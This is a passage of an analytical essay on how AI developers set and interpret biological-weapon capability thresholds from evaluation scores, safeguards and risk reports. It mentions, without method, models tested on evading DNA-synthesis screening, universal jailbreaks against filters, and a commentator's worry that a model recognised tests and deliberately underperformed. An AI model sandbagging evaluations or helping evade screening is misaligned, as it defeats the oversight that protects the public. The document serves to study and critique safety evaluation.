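| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Most common expert answers | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of experts (12) | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| **Critical** | | | |
| Virus-shell packaging (AAV) | 0.600 | Internal and external expert guidance | 0.528 |
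| Protein function (SHP2) | 0.60 | Internal discussion, survey of 14 experts | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | Internal discussion, survey of 14 experts | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | Same, plus a baseline from earlier data | 12.58 |

Three of the four High-level results are above their cutoffs, but the one on tacit knowledge is above only if refusals count as correct. OpenAI also derived that test's 80% cutoff from the most common expert answer to each question, and a group's most common answers are usually better than most of its members would manage alone. The four cutoffs therefore don't require the same level of skill, so "three out of four" counts results that aren't equivalent.

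OpenAI also suspects that models have saturated, or nearly saturated, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, and is considering retiring both. Astra would then be above the cutoff on one remaining test and below it on the other. Counting tests would then produce a tie that a rule would be needed to break, even though Astra itself had not changed. An expert could explain why the two tests deserve different weights, and could also use the red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies that OpenAI considered alongside the scores.

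The Critical verdict needed more guesswork. A model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI thinks the obstacles include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. All four tests cover design or related skills.

The virus-shell test is based on AAV, a virus that scientists engineer to carry genes into cells. The SHP2 test gives the model laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations of a human protein, and the model predicts the rest. A score of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and Astra's score of 0.40 means roughly that its predictions explained 40% of the variation. The cell-entry test uses three little-studied bat coronaviruses and 35 mammals' versions of ACE2, the protein these viruses use to enter cells. The model predicts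 which virus can enter which animal's cells.

In the last test, viruses that infect bacteria evolve over 30 days alongside plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria carry, and the model has to predict which mutations will appear next. Its score depends on how much probability it gave to the mutations that did appear. If OpenAI averaged the natural logarithms of these probabilities, as is usual, a model at the cutoff would have given a typical mutation a probability of about 1 in 12,000, whereas Astra gave about 1 in 290,000.

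OpenAI admits that the cell-entry and phage–plasmid cutoffs, like the SHP2 cutoff, were difficult to set, and it expects to change its cutoffs as it learns more. The virology cutoff is roughly the score of a good virologist. But OpenAI gives no human scores for the Critical-level tests, and a composite score of 0.75 on cell entry doesn't correspond to any known ability to make a weapon. The 14 experts had to imagine what a dangerous model would score, because no such model had attempted the task.

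Someone who distrusts the cutoffs can still ask how wrong they would have to be to change the result. Astra would have reached the SHP2 cutoff if the experts had set it a third lower, and the cell-entry cutoff if they had set it 40% lower. The phage–plasmid cutoff would have had to be about a third more lenient. Those gaps are fairly comfortable, but on AAV a cutoff 12% lower would have been enough. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529 on the AAV test, so Astra's result there was no sign of a recent advance. These comparisons make OpenAI's verdict more convincing than the count alone does, and they are hard to fit into a rule that only checks whether each score is above or below a cutoff.

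Other results in the card suggest greater capability. SecureBio found that the helpful-only version of Astra could rebuild published biological AI models to 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Two versions of Astra were the first models SecureBio had tested that could generate designable proteins within the time and computing limits. Astra also gave the first answer to earn full credit on both of SecureBio's criteria in a test of evading the checks companies run on synthetic DNA orders, though reviewers were unsure whether its method would work in practice.

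An overall judgement should weigh this evidence, even though none of it shows that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI's stated reason for the verdict was that none of the four scores was above its cutoff. In practice, OpenAI used judgement to choose the tests and cutoffs, then reached its conclusion by something close to counting the scores above them.

### What rule the counts imply

Three of the four results were above the cutoff for High, and none were above the cutoff for Critical. This is consistent with a rule that one result above a cutoff is enough, a rule that requires a majority, and several others. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* doesn't specify how many results must be above the cutoff for either level.

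The choice would matter if a later model scored 0.61 on AAV and did no better than Astra on the other three. If one result were enough, OpenAI would have to treat that model as Critical and might have to halt its development, whereas under a majority rule the model would stay at High. Supporters of judgement can reasonably reply that neither answer should be automatic. A model that can engineer virus shells but can't predict how viruses enter cells may be missing something essential, depending on the biology. But OpenAI could still explain in advance which combinations of results would worry it and why.

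Later cards have changed the tests without making the rule clearer. OpenAI reported that the biology evaluations for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, an earlier model specialised for the life sciences, "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below the one for Critical. This describes the capability threshold as if it were a test score. For the next model in the series, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists the same four Critical-level tests as the Astra card. Among the other tests, it adds one of biorisk knowledge, drops the tacit-knowledge test and keeps TroubleshootingBench, so a count of three out of four would not mean the same in that card as it did for Astra.

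OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate headings for the evaluations "used to assess" each level and for "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results OpenAI treats as bearing directly on the verdict. It also creates a risk that OpenAI will give too little weight to its most realistic evidence because nobody has worked out a cutoff for it.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights new evidence of this kind in that card, a simulation of several weeks of laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to design an experiment on harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without further guidance once a run had begun. This task is much closer to the "full engineering cycle" in the Critical definition than predicting how a mutation changes a protein, but OpenAI said it did not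 yet have a cutoff for a concerning result.

OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas from a version of the model without biological safeguards. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. The experts assessed the obstacle that the four scored tests leave out, the need for creative ideas, and no benchmark could easily replace their judgment.

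But the exercise is limited because the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge, while the Critical threshold is partly about what a model can do for an expert. An expert who supplied half of an idea and asked the model to improve it might get much further. The finding is more relevant to whether the model can invent a threat on its own than to whether it could help a skilled biologist.

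OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology, not Critical, the same rating it gave the model's predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, noted that scores had slipped slightly on the High-level tests and improved slightly overall on the Critical-level ones. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was "not so confident" about that, and worried that it might have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

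Outside testing by the non-profit SecureBio gave some support to the verdict. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability. The new model was about three points better than GPT-6 Astra on virology troubleshooting, worse on highly specialised biology, and slightly worse at evading DNA screening. SecureBio's most important finding was that, with the external filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help with evading DNA screening. Earlier models tested in the same way had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. Comparing capability scores with cutoffs would not have revealed this problem.

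### Anthropic's move from rule-outs to arguments

Anthropic used to put more weight on tests that could rule out a threshold. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the higher weapons threshold (CBRN-4) covered help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic's case that the model was below this threshold seems to have depended mostly on a text-based uplift trial, in which people did written tasks rather than laboratory work. The model stayed under the trial's cutoff but was extremely close to it.

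Such a narrow gap would fail the rule-out test described earlier unless the trial was very large. The verdict could still be right. Someone who knew how previous models had performed, and had no reason to expect a sudden jump, could sensibly conclude that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold. But most of their confidence would come from that background knowledge rather than the trial.

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that formalized this kind of reasoning. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the first system card written under the policy, the company now places less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. It publishes regular risk reports covering all its models, and when a new model is significantly more capable, it must discuss how that changes the previous report. The first model assessed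 under the policy, Claude Mythos Preview, had saturated many of Anthropic's concrete tests, so the company could not have relied much on them.

A risk report also addresses a broader question than a capability test. In *CB Threat Models*, part of the same summary, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training to make known weapons, but still considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". The two conclusions are compatible because the risk also depends on filters, access controls and the model's security. The chapter on novel weapons in Anthropic's February report therefore covers how people use its models, what the models can do, and what mitigations are in place before giving an overall assessment.

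Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how the company builds such an argument. Its chapter on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four further claims, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and its direct tests of them. None of these four is as strong as the conclusion, and in two of them Anthropic calls such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

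Several weaker pieces of evidence can together justify a strong conclusion. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that its model has crossed a capability threshold. It then collects four pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the model is below the threshold as if it is above. Any one of these alone would lower the chance of a crossing to about 11%. If the four are independent, together they shift the odds by a factor of 16, to 1 to 64, which lowers the chance to about 1.5%.

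This kind of argument can go wrong if all four pieces of evidence share a fault, for example because the same team failed to draw out the model's full ability each time. The four may then be worth little more than one, in which case the true figure stays near 11%. A developer that weighs everything together therefore needs to explain why its sources would not all be wrong for the same reason. Laboratory studies, outside testers and transcripts of real use are valuable largely because they can fail in different ways.

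### The change to CB-2

Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the same risk report, Anthropic said its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold.

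Anthropic focuses on substitution because it sees rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If that is right, the new wording is better, because it describes the change that would make such weapons much easier to build. "Significantly help" could also cover a good search engine. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new version considers only substitution for scarce expertise. A team that already has a world-class virologist, for instance, might use a model to try ten times as many designs, which could make the team much more dangerous even though the model replaced nobody.

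Anthropic gave the same answer on CB-2 before and after the threshold's wording changed. Under the old wording, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, though it added protections for both, as gentic.news reported. That judgment seems to conflict with Anthropic's later statement that its models may provide significant uplift. Both could be right, since "may" is weaker than "does" and Anthropic could have learned more in the meantime. Still, the old threshold would have been harder to rule out in August than the new one was.

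In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and subtle mistakes. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5, which it also treated as below CB-2. Opus 5.5's test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic "considered disqualifying" in the earlier model. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses still limited how far Opus 5.5 could stand in for a scarce human expert.

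The word "disqualifying" suggests something close to a decision rule, in which any one of these weaknesses is enough to keep a model below CB-2. Such a rule is stricter than adding up strengths and weaknesses, and it fits the idea of substitution, because a brilliant adviser with terrible strategic judgement can't run a weapons programme alone. But the rule also makes a missed crossing more likely if one of the weaknesses turns out not to matter, for example because the model's users can make the strategic decisions themselves.

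### Freedom to reinterpret the results

The main danger of judging the evidence as a whole is that the developer already knows the results when it decides how much weight to give each one. Nearly every test has some real fault, so a developer that dislikes a score can usually find a valid reason to discount it. Even if all the reasons are valid, the verdict can still be biased if the developer looked hard for faults only in the results it disliked.

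OpenAI's choices of tests for Astra don't all favor the same conclusion. It retired two tests on which Astra had scored very badly, giving up evidence that the model was safe. It is considering retiring two others from the High level, and Astra was above the cutoff on both, at least after adjustment for refusals. OpenAI wrote that it had been working on replacements for the retired tests before it began testing Astra, which is reassuring about the choice of tests. It did not give a date for the new cutoffs. The missing date matters less for cell entry, where Astra's score is far from the cutoff, than it would for a near miss like AAV.

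The change to CB-2 is a more serious example, because Anthropic changed the threshold when its models may already have been providing the kind of help that the old wording described. A fixed statistical rule would not have prevented this, since a developer can follow its rule for interpreting scores exactly and still redefine the danger that the scores are supposed to indicate. The best safeguard is to judge current models under both the old and the new definition. Anthropic did part of this by acknowledging the possible uplift.

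Both companies defend such changes by saying they have learned more. Anthropic says its way of assessing risk "must evolve as new evidence emerges", and its August report has a section on its policy changes, including the change to CB-2. OpenAI published the scores from its retired tests one last time so that others could learn from the tests' flaws. These are good replies to the charge of secrecy. A company that had kept using the protein-binding test because its rule required it would have deserved more criticism than OpenAI did.

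Anthropic can also point out that its safeguards don't depend entirely on the verdict. It released Fable 5.1, the general-access version of Mythos 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and kept the expanded safeguards for Opus 5.5, so a wrong verdict on CB-2 would do less harm. How much less depends on whether those safeguards would be enough for a model that could replace a leading weapons scientist, and Anthropic designed the threshold on the assumption that such a model would be a far greater threat.

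Openness about a change doesn't remove the bias, however, and neither company can say how often such judgements are wrong. Experts get better at judging when they find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. A developer that wrongly declares a model below a bioweapons threshold may never find out, because most people who could misuse the model won't try, and those who do may fail for other reasons. Experience therefore justifies less confidence here than in medicine or engineering.

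Developers could keep most of the benefits of judgement while giving up some of the freedom. Before testing a model, they could write down which kinds of evidence will count most, what would make them discard a test, and which combinations of findings would change the verdict, without giving a number for each. Anthropic did a little of this by accident when it published the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 and then held Opus 5.5 to the same list. If the next model overcomes those weaknesses and Anthropic finds a new disqualifying one, readers can see that the standard has changed. Anthropic could improve on this by also saying beforehand what evidence would convince it that a model no longer has each weakness.

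## The case for treating a threshold as reached when it cannot be ruled out

Developers often have to decide how to guard a model before anyone has established what it can do. Supporters of precaution by default want the safeguards on in the meantime. They need to believe only that the model might be dangerous and that leaving a dangerous model unguarded is much worse than guarding a harmless one.

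### How probable a crossing has to be

The rule that Jiang and Yang use for factories, which weighs the costs of the two possible mistakes, also tells a developer when to be cautious. Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed crossing. Applying the safeguards risks an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving them off risks *pM*, so the developer should apply them when

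*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

With the earlier ratio of 19 to 1, the break-even probability is 5%. A developer that puts the chance of a crossing at 10% should treat the threshold as reached, even though it thinks the model is probably below it. If missing a crossing were only four times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the break-even probability would be 20%, and the same developer could release the model without the extra safeguards.

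This calculation depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose they cost 1 unit, and a dangerous model without them would do 20 units of damage on average. If the safeguards prevent all the damage, missing a crossing is 19 units worse than catching it, and the break-even probability is 5%. If they prevent only half, the difference is 9 units and the break-even rises to 10%. A developer with poor safeguards should also consider delaying the release or limiting it to vetted customers, rather than just using the safeguards less often, as the higher break-even would imply.

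Adding safeguards too early is also easier to undo than adding them too late. A developer that raises a false alarm can remove the safeguards once it has better evidence, so the burden may last only a few months. But if someone steals the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of a poorly guarded model, the developer can't recover the stolen copy. This is a reason to add safeguards while testing is still under way.

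No major developer appears to publish a ratio between *F* and *M*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes fairly close by comparing them in words. For models that could help with serious cyberattacks, the company thinks the highest levels of security probably don't justify the harm to innovation, partly because defenders can also use AI. For a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, it recommends exceptional security even if the harm to innovation is substantial.

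The numbers would be very rough. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the company calls the results highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. But even a rough ratio can be useful. If a developer thinks a missed crossing is between 50 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are justified once the probability of a crossing exceeds a break-even point somewhere between about 0.1% and 2%. The developer would then have to apply them to a model with a 5% chance of having crossed, even if the lowest ratio is the right one.

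### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made a precautionary decision of this kind in May 2025. Its framework at the time had numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, and the company had released all its earlier models under level 2. Level 3 applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be comfortably below the threshold, but had seen some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to put the stricter safeguards on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected the first version to need improvement.

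That next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several proxy evaluations, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the level 3 safeguards, but could not rule it out. It released the model with those safeguards and continued the assessment, saying it might go back to level 2 if the results allowed.

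Anthropic reached a different conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model covered by the same system card. The tests included uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and attempts to evade DNA order screening. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 performed better on virus acquisition, showed more worrying behavior in expert red-teaming and used tools better. Sonnet 4 also improved on its predecessor, but its results did not approach the levels that concerned the company.

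The same trial can rule out a threshold for one model but not for another. In a hypothetical uplift trial with ten people in each group, participants' plans score an average of 30% with only the internet, 45% with model A and 60% with model B. Individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer is concerned about any model that might multiply scores by 2.5. Model A multiplied them by 1.5, with an upper 95% confidence bound of about 2.3, so the developer can rule out a 2.5-fold increase. Model B doubled them, with an upper bound of about 3, so the developer can't rule it out.

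Neither model's best estimate reaches the cutoff in this invented trial. The trial doesn't firmly establish that model B helps more than model A, because the 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from about −4 to 34. Two models can therefore receive different verdicts without proof that one helps more than the other. Anthropic's decision to treat Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently is more convincing than if it had rested on a single trial of this size, because several kinds of evidence pointed the same way.

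Anthropic's published reasoning still leaves the standard of proof unclear. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and ask how the company reached it. Anthropic later wrote that it could no longer "confidently" rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic technical background. The words "clearly" and "confidently" imply that the company required some level of confidence, but neither statement includes a figure.

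The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the new filters at first covered only biological ones. The filters were separate AI models that Anthropic trained to monitor conversations as they happened and block a small range of dangerous answers. Anthropic focused on stopping universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences, because it thought an attacker would need help with many steps over a long period. It also strengthened its security against theft, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

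### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar choice when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and determined that neither reached High in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. They were the first models assessed under the second version of OpenAI's framework, so the verdict on biology changed within months.

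OpenAI's wording for ChatGPT agent commits it to less than Anthropic's wording for Opus 4. A developer can lack definitive evidence of a crossing whether the chance of one is 90% or 1%. Anthropic's phrase at least implies that the chance is too high to dismiss. OpenAI's decision to apply the safeguards suggests that it thought the same, but readers have to infer this.

### Google's early warnings

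Google DeepMind tries to deal with uncertainty before a model gets close to a capability threshold, which it calls a critical capability level (CCL). It sets an alert threshold below each CCL. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company studies how close the model is to the CCL and plans a response, which usually includes safeguards.

The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL mainly allows for progress between tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls it a "safety buffer" and explains that if a model is below the alert threshold, the company can assume that no model built before the next regular test will reach the CCL. For instance, if scores rise by two points a month and Google DeepMind tests every three months, the alert threshold has to be at least six points below the CCL. If progress speeds up to four points a month, the gap has to be 12 points,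 or the company has to test twice as often. Google DeepMind says it may do either if the buffer becomes too small.

A buffer of exactly six points would leave no room for errors in the test itself. Google allows for those separately. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind wrote that its decisions include a safety margin for several kinds of uncertainty, such as the limits of its tests and of its theories about how attacks might happen. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly. The report doesn't give the size of the margin, but the label makes precaution the stated default for unclear cases.

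| Model | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert reached; CCL undecided, later judged not reached | Alert reached; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Below alert, under a new definition | Alert reached; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Below alert | Alert reached; CCL not reached |

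The release of Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers, shows the approach working much as intended. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model gave real help with some stages of some attacks, and that the company needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL. Google released it with extra safeguards, including monitoring for misuse and the ability to suspend accounts. Three months later, Google DeepMind announced that further analysis had confirmed the model was below the CCL.

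The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro is harder to interpret because Google had changed its definition of the CCL in the meantime. The old CCL covered models that could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker with scientific protocols and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. The new one covers models whose help adds to the expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and Gemini 3 Pro had not, even though Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and about as well on a virology test.

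Google DeepMind says the new framework better matches real-world harm, and it had other reasons for its verdict. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved them time by summarising public information, and that its answers lacked important details. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which novices worked with AI models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, judging the model under both definitions would have shown how much of the change was due to the model and how much to the wording.

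Google also words its result differently from its standard. Its experts are supposed to decide whether they can rule out additional severe harm, which puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. But the company's summary of their findings makes a weaker claim, that the results "do not show evidence" that Gemini 3 Pro would help the relevant attackers in key stages.

The cybersecurity alert has been active since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's older set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. If those 13 are a fair sample of such tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger still, and Google DeepMind tested it further before concluding that it remained below the CCL. Its Deep Think mode did considerably worse than its ordinary mode after the testers accounted for computing costs.

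Once four successive models have reached the same alert threshold, the alert gives Google little information about the newest one. Google DeepMind allows itself to move an alert threshold if a model has reached it but is still far from the CCL and the risks are acceptable. That makes sense if the company set the original threshold too low, but it also means that a developer under pressure could respond to a warning by moving the threshold.

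Google's 2026 framework added a lower tier, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. One of these levels covers a model's ability to understand its surroundings and avoid oversight. A model reaches it when these abilities are strong enough that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Uncertainty about the danger is therefore enough to trigger action.

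Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, applies the new structure. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it assesses the model separately against the CCL and the tracked level. The April framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks, which the report assesses only against the CCL. With two levels, Google can report that a model has become a significant danger without calling it a severe one.

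### What the phrase leaves out

"Cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, and taken literally it applies to every model, because nobody can prove that the chance of a crossing is zero. A developer that applied its strictest safeguards whenever some doubt remained would have to apply them to all of its models. Anthropic didn't do that when it cleared Sonnet 4, so it must have had some idea of how much doubt was too much.

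The developer doesn't need an exact probability to fix this. With a break-even of 5%, a 10% chance of a crossing leads to the same decision as a 40% chance, while a 2% chance leads to a different one. A developer could therefore publish its break-even and say whether its estimates are all above it, all below it or on both sides. If they are on both sides, it would have a good reason to collect more evidence while the safeguards are running.

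The phrase also becomes less informative as safeguards get cheaper to apply. Once a developer has built its first filters and monitoring systems, it can extend them to later models at much lower cost. In the example above, the safeguards cost 1 unit and prevented 20 units of damage. If extending them to another model costs only 0.2 units, the break-even probability falls from 5% to 1%. The developer should then use them more readily, but readers can infer from its decision only that it thinks the chance of a crossing is above 1%.

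OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card says the model is the first in the Instant line that OpenAI is treating as High in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI had already been using High-level biology safeguards since ChatGPT agent, and it described its overall safety approach for the new model as similar to that for earlier models in the series. Google also kept its safeguards against biological misuse on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, although both models were below the alert threshold.

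Treating the threshold as reached is good for safety in the short term, because the public is protected whether or not the developer has determined that the model crossed it. This becomes a problem if the developer stops trying to find out. If someone finds a way around the filters, or the company wants to relax them for some customers, it will need to know what the model can do without them. A developer that has treated five models in a row as High may have no good estimate of when its models actually reached that level.

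### When the next threshold costs more

Developers are often less cautious about the next threshold up. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed level 3 safeguards, but it did determine that the model didn't need level 4 safeguards, as its policy required before a level 3 release. The incentives are very different at the higher threshold, because a company can fairly easily apply safeguards it has already built, whereas a higher level may require much stronger security or, for a model at the Critical level under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a halt to development.

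A developer can consistently treat a lower threshold as reached but not a higher one, because the higher one is less likely to have been crossed. The same test results can leave serious doubt about the lower threshold and very little about the higher one. For example, a developer might put the chance of a crossing at 30% for the lower threshold and 1% for the higher one. With a 5% break-even for both, it would treat only the lower threshold as reached.

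Under the break-even rule, the higher threshold deserves a different standard if the ratio between the harms of the two mistakes changes. If both mistakes become ten times as harmful, the break-even probability stays at 5%. But if a false alarm becomes 100 times as harmful, because the company has to stop developing its best model, while a missed crossing becomes only ten times as harmful, the break-even probability rises to about 34%. The company could then say its model is below the higher threshold while believing there is a one-in-four chance that it isn't.

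Such a standard might be defensible, but the company would need to argue for it openly, including the claim that the extra damage from a missed crossing is so modest. The damage seems more likely to grow quickly too, since developers reserve their highest thresholds for the worst outcomes. A company can partly avoid this problem by adding protection without declaring a crossing, as Anthropic did for CB-2 when it released Claude Mythos 5.

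The company and the public may also have different break-even probabilities. A developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, through lost customers and delayed products, but most of the damage from a successful biological attack would fall on other people. Suppose a false alarm loses the company 1 unit and a missed crossing does 99 units of damage to society, of which the company would bear 4. The public's break-even is then 1%, while the company's is 20%. For any probability in between, the company would save money by leaving out safeguards that the public should want. This is a reason to give someone other than the developer a say in setting the ratio between the two losses, as well as in interpreting the test results.

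### The cost to legitimate users

A false alarm costs the developer money and can also harm other people. Filters can interrupt vaccine researchers and biology students, and slowing medical research does harm. If a developer leaves these people out when it estimates *F*, its break-even will be too low and it will be cautious when it shouldn't be.

When attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. If 100 out of ten million requests come from people planning an attack, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the rest will block 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

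Anthropic acknowledged that such mistakes were inevitable, but said it had greatly reduced them between its research and the released version, and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It also set up a process to exempt vetted organisations from some of the filters while still monitoring how they used the model. Anthropic described the extra computing power the filters need as moderate.

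Developers can therefore reduce the harm from false alarms by designing better safeguards, as well as by demanding stronger evidence of danger. A company that can filter a few kinds of request and quickly approve a university laboratory can justify precautions at a lower probability of danger than one whose only safeguard is to refuse all questions about viruses. But vetting tends to favour large, established institutions. A student or a small laboratory in a country where the developer has no contacts may find it much harder to get an exemption.

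Google DeepMind's results for Deep Think give a sense of the wider problem, though they concern its safety training in general. The company reported that the model produced less unsafe content than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was 9.9% worse on an automated test of following instructions while remaining safe, and sometimes refused harmless requests.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

A single high threshold makes it much easier to argue that a model hasn't crossed it than that it has. Anyone who claims that a model could help make a novel biological weapon has to show that it can help with the whole process, which no responsible company will test from start to finish. The opposite case requires only one step that the model probably can't manage. Developers acting in good faith may therefore drift towards "not reached".

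A proposal made after the verdict on Mythos 5 would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add intermediate warning levels between them. Each level would correspond to a bottleneck that the model is starting to remove. A developer might set one where novices in an uplift trial finish a task in half the usual time, or where an expert no longer has to correct most of the model's laboratory plans. The developer would announce in advance which extra protections each level triggers.

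Evidence that a model can do part of the job would then be a reason for more protection. At present, a developer can report that its model has become much better at designing proteins but still lacks strategic judgement, and leave the verdict unchanged. With a warning level for design, the improvement alone would trigger a response, and the developer would have to explain any decision not to act. Google's alert thresholds are similar, but they measure how close a model is to the CCL as a whole, and Google can base them partly on expert judgement. The proposed levels would apply to particular steps and depend on measurable results.

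Having more levels helps only if there are safeguards to match. Suppose full safeguards cost 20 units and prevent 100 units of damage, while lighter safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent half of that damage. A developer that can choose only between full safeguards and none should apply them when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 20%. If it can also choose lighter safeguards, it should start using them at 2% and switch to full safeguards at 38%.

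Under this arrangement, a model with a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold would get some protection instead of none. But a model with a 30% chance would now get the lighter safeguards instead of the full ones. That lowers the expected cost from 20 units to 16, but it leaves half of the possible damage unprevented. People who think the damage estimate is too low, or who don't trust the developer's 30% estimate, may prefer the cruder system.

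Uncertain scores are still a problem with warning levels, because a model can score just under one as easily as under any other level. A developer that measures ten bottlenecks will also get more false alarms than one that measures two. The experts have to choose the right bottlenecks, and attackers may find a way around one that looked essential. But a mistake does less harm at a level that triggers a modest increase in protection than at one that halts development. Developers would therefore have less reason to resist a warning, and they could issue one on weaker evidence.

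## Whether sampling error is the uncertainty that matters

Confidence bounds account for sampling error, the random variation that comes from which questions a developer happened to draw. People who prefer to judge the evidence as a whole often reply that this error matters least. It pushes some scores up and others down, and it shrinks as a test gets longer. Adding questions does not reduce systematic error, which pushes scores in one direction.

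Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions in a field but refuses one in six of those, so it scores 50% on average. If it scores 50% on a test of 100 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%, and its upper end is very close to the true figure. If it scores 50% on 10,000 questions, the interval runs from 49% to 51%, and the developer becomes very confident in an estimate that is 10 percentage points too low.

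For a developer that wants to rule out a threshold, refusals are a more serious problem than leaked answers, because errors that lower a score lead to missed crossings, while errors that raise it lead to false alarms. But leaked answers can also hide a crossing if the developer judges a new model by comparing it with an older one whose score they inflated.

### Refused questions

The clearest example is the tacit-knowledge test in the GPT-6 Astra card. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical details that people usually learn only in a laboratory, and its cutoff was 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, which is below the cutoff, but its score rises to 90.00%, above the cutoff, if refusals and deliberately incomplete answers count as correct.

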